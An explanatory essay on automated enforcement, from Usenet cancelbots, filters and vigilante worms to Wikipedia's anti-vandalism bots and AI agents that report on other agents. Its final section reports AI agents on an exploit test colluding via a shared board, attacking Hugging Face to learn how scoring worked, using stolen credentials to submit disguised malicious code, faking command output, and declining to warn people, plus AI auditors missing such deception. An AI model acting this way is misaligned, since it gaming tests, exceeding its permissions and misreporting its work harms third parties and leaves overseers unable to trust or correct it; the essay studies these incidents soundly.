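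Signatures stop an outsider from issuing notices in Lewis's name, but they do not stop anyone from interfering with his real ones. After the mass cancellations of September 1996, a similar attack hit `news.lists.nocem`, the newsgroup that then carried the notices. A notice is an article like any other, so subscribers lose the advice if a server deletes or refuses the notice before they act on it. Readers who collected their notices once a day were presumably more exposed than servers that processed each one on arrival. The attack shows that an advisory system can be sabotaged through a binding system it depends on, but it does not show that anyone had misused the notices themselves.

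A trusted issuer can also misuse notices. According to InterNetNews, its program does not check whether the newsgroups named in a notice are the ones where the articles appeared, because the administrator already trusts the issuer. A dishonest issuer could therefore probably get around a site's exception for a newsgroup by naming a different one.

### Authenticated cancels

Brad Templeton wanted to keep cancels, including those against spam, but make forged ones useless. In an undated proposal, he described two kinds of proof. An author could attach a "cancel lock" to an article and later cancel the article by revealing the secret that opened the lock. Anyone else would need a digital signature and a certificate stating what they could cancel. The certificate might cover a moderator's newsgroup, or all of Usenet for a trusted spam canceller.

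Templeton expected users to take years to adopt either kind, so he also planned a quicker transition. A few dozen major sites would stop passing on unauthenticated cancels and instead rewrite each one as an `oldcancel`, a command that older servers would ignore because they did not recognise it. Two or three special sites would collect these messages and email each article's author. If the author replied, even with a blank message, the special site would issue a signed cancel. Templeton estimated that authors sent only about 1,000 cancels a day, so the work would be manageable.

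The plan could have stopped most forged cancels within days of the software being ready, as Templeton claimed, because the major sites carried so much of the traffic. But it would have let a few dozen administrators decide which cancels reached everybody else. Templeton thought the existing spam cancellers might even run the special sites, which would have done little to reassure people who already distrusted those cancellers.

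The simpler half of the proposal survived. Simon Lyall wrote a draft standard for cancel locks in November 1998, and *Cancel-Locks in Netnews Articles* (Baeuerle, 2018) turned it into an official standard almost twenty years later. Cancel locks rely on a hash, a calculation that turns any text into a short string and is practically impossible to reverse. Baeuerle's example works as follows, with Ann as the author.

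1. Ann's newsreader stores a secret, `ExampleSecret`. (A real one should be long and random.) She posts an article with the ID `<12345@mid.example>`.
2. The newsreader combines the secret with the ID to produce a key for this article, which begins `qv1VXHYi`. It keeps the key private.
3. It hashes the key. The result, which begins `s/pmK/3g`, is the lock, and the newsreader puts it in the article's Cancel-Lock line for everyone to see.
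4. When Ann wants to withdraw the article, the newsreader works out the key again and puts it in the Cancel-Key line of her cancel.
5. Each server hashes the key it has received. The result matches the lock on the stored article, so the server knows that the cancel is valid.

A forger can copy Ann's name and address and see the lock on her article, but to cancel the article they would have to find a key that produces that lock. Everyone can see the key once Ann has sent her cancel, but it works only for that one article. If someone steals her secret, they can cancel every article she has locked with it, so Baeuerle suggests changing it regularly.

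The author's server and a newsgroup's moderator can each add their own lock before the article goes out. Cancel-Lock therefore covers authors and most of the people Skirvin counted as officially in charge of them. A volunteer who finds the article later on another server cannot add a lock, so a spam cancelbot cannot use the system. Unlike a PGP signature, Cancel-Lock does not reveal whether the same person wrote two articles, which matters to people who post anonymously.

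Cancel-Lock does not judge whether an article is spam, so it does not produce the usual kind of false positive. Its typical error is to refuse a genuine request. For example, according to InterNetNews' *inn-secrets.conf*, if an administrator sets a secret for the site but none for its users, every article gets a lock that only the administrator can open, and authors may be unable to withdraw their own posts.

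Adoption has been slow. Baeuerle complained in 2018 that "newsreaders from the last millennium are still in heavy use". A server can add locks and keys for people with old software, but only if it can reliably identify those users.

### Filtering on arrival

An administrator can install a filter without anyone else's permission or help. Cleanfeed, a widely used one, examines each article before the server stores it or passes it on. According to its manual, *Cleanfeed*, the program computes a checksum of the article's text and counts how often that checksum has appeared. Once the count reaches a limit set by the administrator, the program rejects all further copies but, unlike the cancellers, leaves the first few in place. It keeps the checksum on record while copies are still arriving, and the manual recommends keeping it for 24 hours after they stop.

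Spammers responded by changing each copy slightly so that the checksums differed. Cleanfeed can therefore remove spaces and punctuation and convert capitals to lowercase before it computes the checksum, so "Buy NOW!!" and "buy now" count as the same text. It has other methods for handling random additions, which this step would not remove.

A second test ignores the text and looks for many articles of the same length from the same machine within a short time. It catches spam that the checksum misses, but it can also count innocent posts, such as ten-line replies that two customers of one provider send within the same minute. According to the manual, false positives are somewhat more likely with this test, so the limit should be higher. Cleanfeed also has a list of known spammers' domains and a rule against binaries in text newsgroups. Administrators can turn off all filtering by content,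 which the manual suggests for "paranoid lawyers, or paranoid customers".

If Cleanfeed rejects a legitimate article at one site, only readers there and at sites that get all their news from it lose the article. The person who posted it probably never finds out, since the rejection appears at most in the administrator's log. Some programmers therefore prefer to let more spam through. *PyClean*, a later filter, is cautious by default because its programmer, who uses the name crooks, considers accidentally removing valid posts worse than filtering too little.

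An impostor has little to gain from a filter because the filter does not act on commands sent from outside. Cleanfeed also detects one of the methods HipCrime's program used, and starts rejecting articles when too many from one machine are marked as replacements for earlier ones.

Filters also put less load on a site's computers. University of Toronto's *The performance benefits of a despammed newsfeed* explains that computers could examine an article in memory much faster than write it to disk. A site that relied on cancels had to store the spam, store the cancel, and then delete the spam. NoCeM took less work than cancels because one notice could cover many articles, but the site still had to store the spam first.

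### Usenet II

In 1997 a group of experienced administrators proposed the `net` hierarchy, a set of newsgroups that only sites following certain rules could exchange. *Group Proposes Usenet2* (Lange, 1997) reported that the rules required a genuine return address and banned binaries. Limits on crossposting and repeated posts dealt with ordinary spam. A steering committee ran the network and appointed a "czar" for each part of it, while each site was responsible for its own users.

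The administrators called a site that followed the rules "sound". Russ Allbery's *Introduction and INN* explained how to set one up. The administrator configured the server to refuse `net` articles from every neighbour that was not sound, removed the `net` newsgroups from its ordinary feeds, and created separate feeds for sound neighbours. These feeds carried only articles labelled `4gh`. If a sound site sent an article to an outsider, Allbery called this a leak, which was undesirable but allowed. Letting an unsound article in was a hole, which broke the rules.

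The design kept impostors out because a spammer could forge the label but still needed a sound site to accept the article. Inside the network, a program called `net.monitor` used ordinary cancels to remove articles that broke the rules, though Allbery promised better methods in time. Usenet II therefore still had a cancelbot, but sites had agreed to this one by joining.

The border sometimes blocked legitimate articles by mistake. An article could leak out and reach a sound site through an unsound neighbour before it arrived by the proper route. Older versions of the InterNetNews software rejected this first copy, recorded its ID, and then rejected the proper copy as well. Allbery recommended a short patch that fixed the problem.

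Hoyt Hudson, an executive at a Chicago internet provider, asked Lange who would decide whether people were following the rules, and said it sounded like "a Big Brother scenario". But nobody had to join Usenet II, and its committee had no power over the rest of Usenet. Early participants included the New York provider Panix, the archive Deja News, Stanford and Penn State. Usenet II never replaced the older network, and its web site went offline around 2010. To use it, people had to move their conversations to new newsgroups, whereas a filter cleaned up the newsgroups they already read.

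### What servers did by 2000, and what they do now

Nobody seems to have measured how much spam each method removed in 2000, and the best accounts from just before then differ. In September 1999, Skirvin still credited Cosmo Roadkill with cancelling most of Usenet's spam. But *DON'T SPEW* (Hambridge and Lunde, 1999), a set of guidelines on spam published that June, reported that cancelbots were losing favour because they generated as much traffic as the spam, and that many news administrators were beginning to write filters instead.

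*反制濫用 TANet News 系統之研究* (1998), a Taiwanese paper on the island's academic network, had reached the same conclusion about cancels. Its proportions of spam, cancels and useful articles in Usenet traffic exactly match those an administrator had given a year earlier in CNN's report on the UUNET penalty, so the paper may have repeated those figures instead of confirming them. The volume of news was a real concern for the network, because news had made up about 29% of its traffic with the rest of the internet in April 1997.

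Both accounts from 1999 could be right. Cosmo may have sent cancels for most spam while a growing number of servers had already rejected it on arrival, so the cancels had no effect on those servers. By 2000, filters probably removed most spam at well-run sites, and cancels removed most of it at the others. There was less doubt five years later, when someone on the InterNetNews mailing list asked what people used against spam and Allbery (2005), in *INN and Spam Filtering*, replied, "Cleanfeed is what most people use."

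InterNetNews went further in version 2.7, which stopped automatically accepting strangers' cancels. *Parametring cancel processing (Cancel-Lock vs unauthenticated cancels)* (Élie, 2022) described four settings.

| Setting | Article with a lock | Article without a lock |
|---|---|---|
| `require-auth` | deleted only if the cancel has a matching key | never deleted by a cancel |
| `auth` | deleted only if the cancel has a matching key | deleted by any cancel |
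| `none` | never deleted by a cancel | never deleted by a cancel |
| `all` | deleted by any cancel | deleted by any cancel |

The default is `require-auth`, or `none` if the installed version lacks Cancel-Lock. In the same discussion, Allbery (2022) argued for `none` in that case because the software "may as well be more secure by default". Under all four settings, the server passes cancels on to its neighbours unless a filter rejects them, so each site decides only for itself. NoCeM notices work even where cancels are off. On a server with the default settings, an outside volunteer can therefore delete an article only if the administrator has chosen to trust that volunteer's notices.

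Not every server has these defaults. The 2024 guide to NoCeM still described servers as accepting cancels by default, which is true of older versions of InterNetNews. Its example was `news.usenet.ovh`, whose operators had to change their settings to refuse cancels from a program called miakibot because of past abuse.

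## Later defenders: Blue Frog, counter-worms and Wikipedia's bots

While Usenet's administrators were turning to filters, people elsewhere were sending programs to fight abuse on machines they did not own. In 2003 an unknown programmer released a worm called Welchia. An Israeli company used a complaint program called Blue Frog in 2006, and in 2017 another anonymous programmer used BrickerBot to disable insecure devices. None of them had permission from everyone they affected. Wikipedia also relied on volunteers' bots, but it required the operators to get approval first.

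### Welchia

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. People first noticed the Blaster worm on 11 August 2003, and infections peaked two days later. It spread between Windows computers through a flaw for which Microsoft had released a patch in July. Another worm, Welchia, appeared on 18 August and used the same flaw. It deleted any copy of Blaster it found, tried to download and install Microsoft's patch, and then searched for more computers to enter.

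Welchia's author never came forward, so the motive is a guess based on what the program did. The code contained a greeting to the author's wife and baby and a promise that the worm would remove itself in 2004, but no explanation. Welchia deleted Blaster, but according to Microsoft it sometimes failed to install the patch, and an unpatched computer was still open to the next worm.

Welchia's search for new computers caused most of the trouble. It sent out short messages to find addresses where a machine would answer. If 1,000 infected computers in one company each sent 100 of these messages a second, for example, the company's network would have to carry 100,000 a second. After Welchia removed Blaster from a computer, it started searching from the same machine, so the traffic continued. In September the US State Department found Welchia on its network and shut the network down for nine hours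 to get rid of it.

Welchia is hard to defend as necessary, because Blaster's infections had peaked five days before Welchia appeared. Many owners would presumably have installed the patch anyway, and Welchia also entered vulnerable computers that Blaster had never reached. Deleting another worm doesn't prove good intentions either. In 2004 the Netsky worm removed versions of two rivals, Bagle and Mydoom, and its code contained insults to their authors. By June of that year there were about 29 versions of Netsky and 28 of Bagle.

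### Blue Frog

Blue Frog ran only on the computers of people who had chosen to install it. Its maker, Blue Security, wanted to persuade spammers to take these people off their mailing lists. The system worked in three steps:

1. Members registered their email addresses in the company's "Do Not Intrude" registry and reported the spam they received.
2. The company checked that the spam met its guidelines, then complained to the provider hosting the advertised web site, to other anti-spam groups and to the authorities.
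3. If that failed, it sent instructions to the members' computers, which visited the advertised site and left one opt-out request for each spam message the member had received.

The company said it had about half a million members. If a spammer wrote to 100,000 of them and their computers all complained within an hour, the site would get about 28 requests a second. A large site could probably handle that, but a small one might fail. Each request was a reasonable reply to an unwanted message, but together they could have much the same effect as an attack. The company's check in the second step also protected bystanders. Without it, someone could have sent out spam advertising a competitor's site so that Blue Frog would overload that site.

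The registry stored addresses only as hashes, so nobody could read them, and spammers could use a free tool to remove members from their lists. But the tool also let spammers identify the members whose addresses they already had. A spammer who put in a million addresses and got 990,000 back could compare the two lists to find the 10,000 that belonged to members, and then threaten those people.

On 1 May 2006 members began receiving intimidating emails, some of which claimed that spammers had extracted the whole registry. Attackers also flooded Blue Security's servers with traffic. The company then redirected visitors from its web address to its blog, which the blogging company Six Apart hosted. The attack traffic followed and brought down Six Apart's servers, and about 2,000 other blogs were reportedly unreachable for several hours.

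Blue Security said it had not known about the attack when it made the change. It believed that one of the attackers had tricked a large internet provider into cutting off its traffic. Todd Underwood of Renesys, a company that monitored internet routing, disputed this, and a Renesys representative compared the redirection to pushing a burning couch from one's own house to a neighbour's. The journalist Brian Krebs gave a more charitable explanation, reporting that attackers had disabled the servers that translated Blue Security's web address. Its chief executive, Eran Reshef, could therefore have been telling the truth about the lost traffic but mistaken about the cause.

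Reshef said a spammer known as PharmaMaster had told him that Blue Security had found "the right solution to stop spam". Reshef had an interest in repeating this praise, but spammers probably would not have gone to so much trouble if the program had not bothered them. On 16 May, the company gave up. Some users planned a version without a central server that could be attacked, but they seem to have abandoned it.

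### BrickerBot

In 2016 malware called Mirai took over cameras and other networked devices, many of which still had their factory passwords, and used them to flood web sites, including Krebs's, with traffic. BrickerBot looked for similar devices, logged in by guessing passwords, then corrupted their storage, deleted their files and disconnected them from the internet. This prevented the devices from joining attacks but also made them unusable.

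BrickerBot's creator, who used the name janit0r, called the project "Internet Chemotherapy" and presented it as a response to manufacturers and providers who would not secure their products. janit0r announced BrickerBot's retirement on 10 December 2017 and claimed to have disabled more than ten million devices.

Nobody has confirmed that number. The security company Radware discovered BrickerBot in April 2017, when it attacked one of the company's decoy devices. Radware recorded 1,895 attempts in four days, which shows what BrickerBot tried to do but not how many real devices it destroyed. Outsiders would struggle to count them, because a ruined device looks the same over the network as an unplugged one. When tens of thousands of modems failed at two Indian phone companies in July 2017, janit0r claimed responsibility. That claim is the main evidence that BrickerBot caused the outage.

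Like the Usenet Death Penalty, BrickerBot harmed customers over a problem that a company was better placed to fix. Most of the devices' owners had probably never heard of Mirai, and they couldn't tell from a dead device why it had stopped working. The death penalty at least came with a warning, and volunteers could lift it, whereas BrickerBot disabled some devices permanently.

Hajime, which researchers discovered in October 2016, had already taken a less destructive approach. It also broke into insecure devices, but apparently tried to protect them from other malware. It contained no tools for attacking web sites, but the owners still had to trust the stranger who controlled their devices not to add such tools later.

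### Why motive is no defence

Computer-misuse law mostly disregards the motive for acts like these. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to send out a program that intentionally damages a computer without authorisation, and guilt under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 similarly depends on whether people knew they had no permission. Neither has an exception for helping the owner, although a judge may consider motive when sentencing. One reason is that a stranger doesn't know what the owner knows. For example, a hospital may have postponed a patch because it would break the software that runs a scanner. Another is that any intruder can claim to be helping, and the owner has to investigate the break-in whether or not the claim is true. These laws clearly cover Welchia and BrickerBot. Blue Frog is a harder case because its members visited public web sites, so a court would have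 had to decide whether the company meant to persuade the sites' owners or to overload the sites.

### Permission on Wikipedia

Bots make about 15% of all edits to Wikipedia, according to *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026). The English edition's bot policy requires operators to describe each task precisely and show that other editors want it done. The Bot Approvals Group, a committee that has existed in some form since 2004, usually allows a short trial first. The operator must review the trial edits and repair any mistakes. Each new task needs a new approval.

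Each bot has its own account, which names the operator. Operators must answer questions politely and promptly and are responsible for repairing any damage. By custom, a bot makes at most twenty edits a minute unless it has approval to go faster. Any administrator can block a bot that malfunctions or goes beyond its task.

Skirvin had asked cancelbot operators for many of the same things, but nobody could make them comply. The operator of Cosmo Roadkill ignored complaints for years. A Wikipedia bot operator who did that could lose the bot's approval, and one administrator's block would stop the bot for every reader, because Wikipedia is a single site. Mistakes are also easier to fix, because the site keeps earlier versions of every page and anyone can undo a bot's edit in a few seconds. A cancelled Usenet article came back only if somebody had a copy and posted it again.

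Committee approval only partly settles whom the enforcers represent. The policy warns that agreement among a few people on a little-read page has "frequently resulted in controversy" when more editors heard of it. Lemley had made much the same complaint about Usenet's administrators. On Wikipedia, though, editors who find out late can reopen the discussion and have the approval withdrawn.

The policy also generally forbids bots from making unsupervised changes that depend on context. A bot may not correct spelling unsupervised, for instance, because it would eventually alter a misspelling that belongs in a quotation. The policy makes an exception for undoing vandalism, provided that the community has accepted the bot's rate of false positives.

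### ClueBot NG and its error rate

ClueBot NG is the main bot that uses this exception. Earlier anti-vandalism bots looked for suspicious words and caught only 5% to 10% of vandalism. Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG* explains how this one decides:

1. Volunteers label a large set of past edits as vandalism or constructive, and the software learns from them.
2. For each new edit, a neural network combines many statistics, including how often the added words appear in vandalism, into a score from 0 to 1.
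3. The operators choose a false-positive rate, the share of good edits that they are willing to have the bot revert.
4. The software works out which score to use as the threshold. It does this with labelled edits that it has not learned from, and picks the threshold that catches the most vandalism without exceeding the chosen rate.
5. The bot reverts edits above the threshold, with some exceptions. It spares trusted users and experienced editors with few warnings, and normally reverts the same person on the same page only once a day.

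Because of the last exception, people can restore an edit the bot wrongly removed by making it again. Administrators can also turn the bot off by changing one page to "False".

The main dispute during the bot's trial in November 2010 was how many mistakes to allow. In Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), Christopher Breneman, who wrote the detection software, said that the share of good edits wrongly reverted had started at 0.5% and that he had soon lowered it to 0.25%. An editor called Stepheng3 argued that 0.25% was worse than it sounded. If a tenth of all edits are vandalism and the bot catches 60% of it, then for every 1,000 edits it correctly reverts 60 and wrongly reverts about 2.25, so one revert in 28 is a mistake. At 2,500 reverts a day, the bot would wrongly revert about 90 good edits daily.

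Another critic, Peter Karlsen, wanted a rate of 0.1%, but pointed out that a stricter setting would not make the average revert more reliable if it also reduced the amount of vandalism caught in the same proportion. The bot's later statistics can be used to check this, again assuming that a tenth of edits are vandalism.

| False-positive rate | Vandalism caught | Correct reverts per 1,000 edits | Wrong reverts per 1,000 edits | Share of reverts that are wrong |
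|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 55% | 55 | 2.25 | 3.9%, or 1 in 25 |
| 0.1% | 40% | 40 | 0.9 | 2.2%, or 1 in 45 |

The stricter setting made reverts more reliable but left people 15 more acts of vandalism to deal with per 1,000 edits. The real error rates should be somewhat lower than these, because the statistics don't account for the exceptions in the fifth step.

Breneman raised the threshold on 29 November and estimated the new false-positive rate at about 0.1%, since the bot made no mistakes on the 963 good edits in the test set. But a bot with a true rate of 0.25% would also make no mistakes on 963 good edits about 9% of the time. Breneman had said that the test set was too small to set such a low rate accurately.

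The critics worried most about newcomers. Stepheng3 found that most of the people the bot wrongly reverted had made fewer than ten edits, and thought they were unlikely to return. Breneman objected that nobody had proved this. One of the people affected wrote that the warning had not made clear that they could simply repeat the edit, and that reporting the mistake looked daunting. The bot also once restored vandalism that somebody had just removed. Karlsen suggested that it judge its own reverts as if another user had made them. ARMM had needed the same kind of check on its own output. An administrator once turned the bot off, then reversed the decision about a day later.

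Even so, Wikipedia has better evidence of its bots' usefulness than Usenet ever had. Chris Lewis's strike in 1998 was a poor test because another canceller kept working. ClueBot NG broke down several times in 2011, and R. Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker compared those periods with normal ones. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that they found damaging edits lasted far longer without the bots.

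### Whether good bots fight

Approval did not obviously stop bots from working against each other. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) reported "fights" between well-meaning bots that sometimes went on for years. The researchers collected every edit to 13 language editions of Wikipedia over roughly its first ten years, identified 1,549 bots and counted reverts, edits that restored a page exactly to an earlier version. On the English edition, a bot reverted other bots 105 times on average, while a human editor reverted other humans 3 times.

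Bots make far more edits than people do, which explains much of the difference. Only about 0.2% of the bots' edits reverted another bot, whereas 7.9% of human edits reverted another human. But bots were more likely to revert each other back, which happened in 46% of the bot pairs with any reverts between them and 9% of such human pairs. Tsvetkova and colleagues thought the likely cause was that the bots' owners had no formal way to coordinate. They found that most of the reverts came from bots that maintained links between language editions. They believed the conflict ended in 2013, when a central database took over those links.

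Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, asked whether these reverts were fights. Many came from fixing redirects, pages that send readers to another title. Suppose page A redirects to page B. Someone renames B to C, so a bot changes A to point to C. Months later someone else changes the name back to B, and a second bot points A to B again. This counts as a revert because it restores the earlier version exactly. Yet both bots did what their operators wanted, and they may even have run the same code, so any disagreement was between the two people who renamed the page.

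To find out how common this was, Geiger and Halfaker collected 561,936 reverts of one bot by another in the articles of seven language editions up to the end of 2016. The median revert came 62 days after the original edit, and in 93.9% of cases the other bot never reverted back on that article. They sorted the reverts by matching the short notes that bots leave with their edits against more than 60 text patterns, and checked random samples by hand. Redirects and links between languages accounted for 95.8%. By their most cautious estimate, at most 4% of the reverts were conflicts. Counting only unexplained or openly hostile reverts that were part of a repeated exchange and came within 180 days, they found 3,007, or about 0.5% of the total.

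The 46% and the 93.9% can both be right because they measure different things. Tsvetkova and colleagues looked at whether two bots had ever reverted each other anywhere on the site, while Geiger and Halfaker looked at whether a bot had answered a revert on the same article. Two bots that fix thousands of redirects will eventually undo each other's work somewhere without being in conflict.

Some of the fights between bots were real. From April 2010 to October 2012, one bot kept lengthening certain links and another kept shortening them, 41 times in all, before anyone noticed. In July 2016 a bug made CyberBot II remove references that it was supposed to repair. AnomieBOT put them back, and the two bots reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages. CyberBot II still described its edits as "rescuing" sources in its notes, so sorting edits by their notes can miss this kind of fault. CyberBot II's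 operator turned it off and fixed it soon after people complained.

Geiger and Halfaker make the better case about how common fights were, because they examined what the bots were doing. Both were longtime contributors who had worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, so they might have been inclined to think well of its bots, but they published their data and code for others to check. Their examples still support a weaker form of the original claim, since two harmless programs did undo each other's work for two and a half years. Neither study covers the bots' effect on people, which ClueBot NG's critics cared about. *Machines in the Margins* (2025), a review of research on automation in Wikipedia, cites a finding that users reacted more strongly to "policing" bots than to bots that did chores.

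### Moderation bots in 2025 and 2026

The Wikimedia Foundation now offers its own tool, Automoderator, which each language community can adjust or turn off. It has replaced the volunteers' bot on the Spanish edition. In Wikimedia's *Quantitative analysis comparing anti-vandalism bots and Automoderator*, staff tested it on 4,508 edits that people made to the Simple English edition in the last week of January 2026. They used a threshold they expected to produce about 1% errors, based on data from the Indonesian edition. Automoderator would have reverted around 500 of the edits, nearly as many as everyone on the site reverted that week. A staff member doubted that all of these reverts would be correct and concluded that the threshold probably did not suit this edition. An error rate that one community has measured and accepted may therefore be a poor guide to the error rate in another.

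The existing bot on the Simple English edition had an error rate of 6.2%, measured as the share of its reverts that someone other than the original author later undid. This measure misses every mistake that nobody corrected. It is closer to the measure behind Stepheng3's figure of one in 28, and the result is not comparable with ClueBot NG's 0.1%.

On Reddit, a discussion site where volunteers moderate each community, *The Gray Area* (2026) found that bots took 44% of moderation actions but produced 87% of the cases that moderators disagreed about. A bot's action was therefore roughly eight times as likely as a human's to cause a disagreement. Some of these cases are moderators correcting a bot, which is how the system should work, but according to the study, bots tend to remove too much and some communities have too few people to correct them.

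Mastodon resembles Usenet more closely because it consists of independent servers that exchange posts and set their own rules. *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse* (2025) examined 50 of these servers, 13 of which prohibited bots. All 50 had posts from accounts that declared themselves to be bots.

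## AI agents that report on, audit or act against other agents

AI agents now sold to consumers can work across many sites, whereas most bots on Wikipedia and Reddit do one job on one site. OpenAI launched its personal agents, Dots, in September 2026 and opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December. Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through any account the user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for its rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half, as CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

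A defender agent, one that polices other agents, has the least power if it can only report what it saw. It has more if people rely on its account of events they can't fully check themselves, and the most if it can remove a post or block an account.

### Two hotlines

In September 2026 two services began taking reports from agents about other agents, according to Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026). Begeek's *Des hotlines pour que les IA puissent dénoncer d'autres IA* (2026) explains how they differ. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, built one of them, the AI Contact Hotline, which suits agents in a sandbox, a closed environment with little or no internet access. Online, such an agent can often only send a GET request, the message a browser sends to fetch a web page, so it writes its report into the address of the page it requests. If it asks for a page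 called `agent-7-is-using-a-stolen-password`, the hotline receives that text even if no such page exists.

Agents had already used GET requests to break rules. In one incident, according to Begeek, they wrote messages on a German wiki this way. A sandbox that lets reports out can also leak passwords or private data, so a developer who allows requests to the hotline has to block requests to other destinations and trust whoever reads what the hotline receives.

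The other service, agenthotline.ai, is for agents with full internet access. It gives them a one-line command to run in a terminal, so they don't need a browser or email address. It also accepts reports from people, with the option of making a report public.

Begeek does not identify who runs agenthotline.ai, or who would investigate a report and stop the agent concerned. On Usenet, people could complain to a spammer's provider, which could close the account. An agent that reports another may not be able to identify the company or person running the other agent. False reports are also easy to make, because neither a plain GET request nor a command that needs no email address proves who sent it. Someone could falsely accuse a competitor's agent, and an investigator would need records of that agent's actions to check the accusation.

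In August, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, was drafting rules for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), participating companies would have to disclose certain incidents involving agents and keep detailed records of what went wrong. SAFE's reporters would at least be identifiable, but the rules would cover only companies that joined, and each would be reporting partly on itself.

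### Whether agents take the chance to report

In tests, AI models have readily reported people. In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its Claude 4 models might report a user to the authorities if they saw evidence of wrongdoing and had instructions to "take initiative". Theo Browne then built SnitchBench to test whether other models would do the same, as the programmer Simon Willison explained in *t3dotgg/SnitchBench*. Willison gave models evidence of fraud and a tool for sending email. Dubach's *Your AI Assistant Might Rat You Out* quotes his conclusion that "they pretty much all will" report it. Anthropic's researchers had also warned that Claude Opus 4 might go further than reporting and try to lock a user out of the system.

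These models were reporting people, but in July 2026 agents had a chance to report each other. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do and what risks they pose, describes the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw. This was impossible for perhaps 30% to 40% of the programs. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a software store they all used. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly hoping to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

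Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts for any agent that had tried to warn a person or thought about it. It found ten passages, of which three to six were real examples, or at most about one transcript in 200. In each real example, the agent briefly considered raising the alarm but didn't.

The few agents that considered reporting gave up for different reasons. One noticed exposed passwords but decided that reporting them was not its task. Another thought it had found evidence of a massive security breach at Hugging Face, but there was no user in its session to tell. Others treated the message board as the authority. One of them saw a private key in a log and posted an urgent call for containment on the board, asking for help from agents that were taking part in the attack.

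The set-up probably explains much of the contrast with Willison's result. His models had the evidence and a tool for contacting the authorities, whereas OpenAI's agents were working on another task while other agents encouraged them to join in. A hotline would have helped the agents that saw no way to report, but not those that considered reporting outside their responsibility. The agents would also have had to know about it already, because METR found that even those that regretted having no channel never looked for one.

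Neither result shows how often agents would report wrongly. Willison's models had evidence of fraud to report, so his experiment can't show how many would accuse an honest company, and OpenAI's agents sent no reports.

Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, objects to the whole approach. Begeek reports his concern that training agents to watch each other could teach them bad norms and lead towards an automated surveillance state. He would prefer to show them examples of good cooperation, such as friendly forums. His concern applies more to training agents to look for things to report than to a hotline, which only gives them a way to report. July's events also count against his alternative, because the agents' message board was already a friendly forum in most respects. The agents shared discoveries freely, apologised for false alarms, and sometimes gave up their own chance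 of passing the test to help the others, but they were cooperating on something they should not have been doing.

### METR's audit

Two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, investigated the attack with Greenblatt. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices between late July and mid-August and published their findings on 26 August. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. If the average transcript had four million tokens, or about three million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 200 hours to read one and about 130 working years to read all 1,300.

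The investigators therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's own models, do most of the reading. OpenAI raised the investigators' limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. At the higher rate, one pass through transcripts of that assumed length would take 13 minutes. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free credits, or roughly $300 per transcript.

The main searches worked in four steps:

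1. The investigators chose a kind of behaviour to look for, such as deceiving people or tampering with transcripts. They ran twelve of these searches on the full set.
2. The model read every part of every transcript and listed the passages that seemed relevant. It explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5.
3. Another agent read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the rest, went back to some of the transcripts, and wrote a report.
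4. The investigators read the reports and checked what they could against the transcripts.

The final analysis became the bottleneck. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to understand, and often failed to highlight the most important findings. For three of the twelve searches, the investigators didn't have time to read or use much of the final analysis.

The investigators caught several errors. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, which nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for deception missed every case in which agents had faked the recorded output of their own commands. When the investigators later searched for tampering specifically, they found at least 96 successful fakes, in about 7% of the transcripts.

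The auditing agents also tended to interpret events the way the audited agents did. One of OpenAI's agents had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made it look harmless. The auditing agent's account did not make clear that the submission was malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked a second agent to review the case, and it suggested that the first auditing agent might have exaggerated, because the other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

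GPT-5.6 Sol was also a suspect, because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. The rest ran on an OpenAI research model that the company had not meant to release. METR noticed no specific lie in the audit but was not confident that it would have detected one. METR also worried that reading about agents working together against the rules might make an auditing agent more likely to do the same.

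How well the investigators could check a finding depended on whether they had something to compare it with.

| Finding | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The transcripts cover nearly all the activity on the message board | An agent traced 100 random messages to their authors | It identified the author of 99 |
| When each action took place | The investigators hid about 139,000 known times, one at a time, and estimated each from the others | Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds; the worst was about nine hours out |
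| Hardly any agent considered warning a person | Review of the ten passages found | Three to six were real |
| Why 100 agents joined the attack in its busiest hour | No careful check | An agent detected interest in the scoring program in 97 |

For the first check, the investigators took 15 messages about the attack and looked for their writers in the roughly 285 transcripts OpenAI had originally supplied. They found only three. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample, concluded that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and provided about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. The table shows the result for the final set. If that set had included the writers of only 95% of the messages, a sample of 100 would have come out this well about 4% of the time, so the set was almost certainly close to complete.

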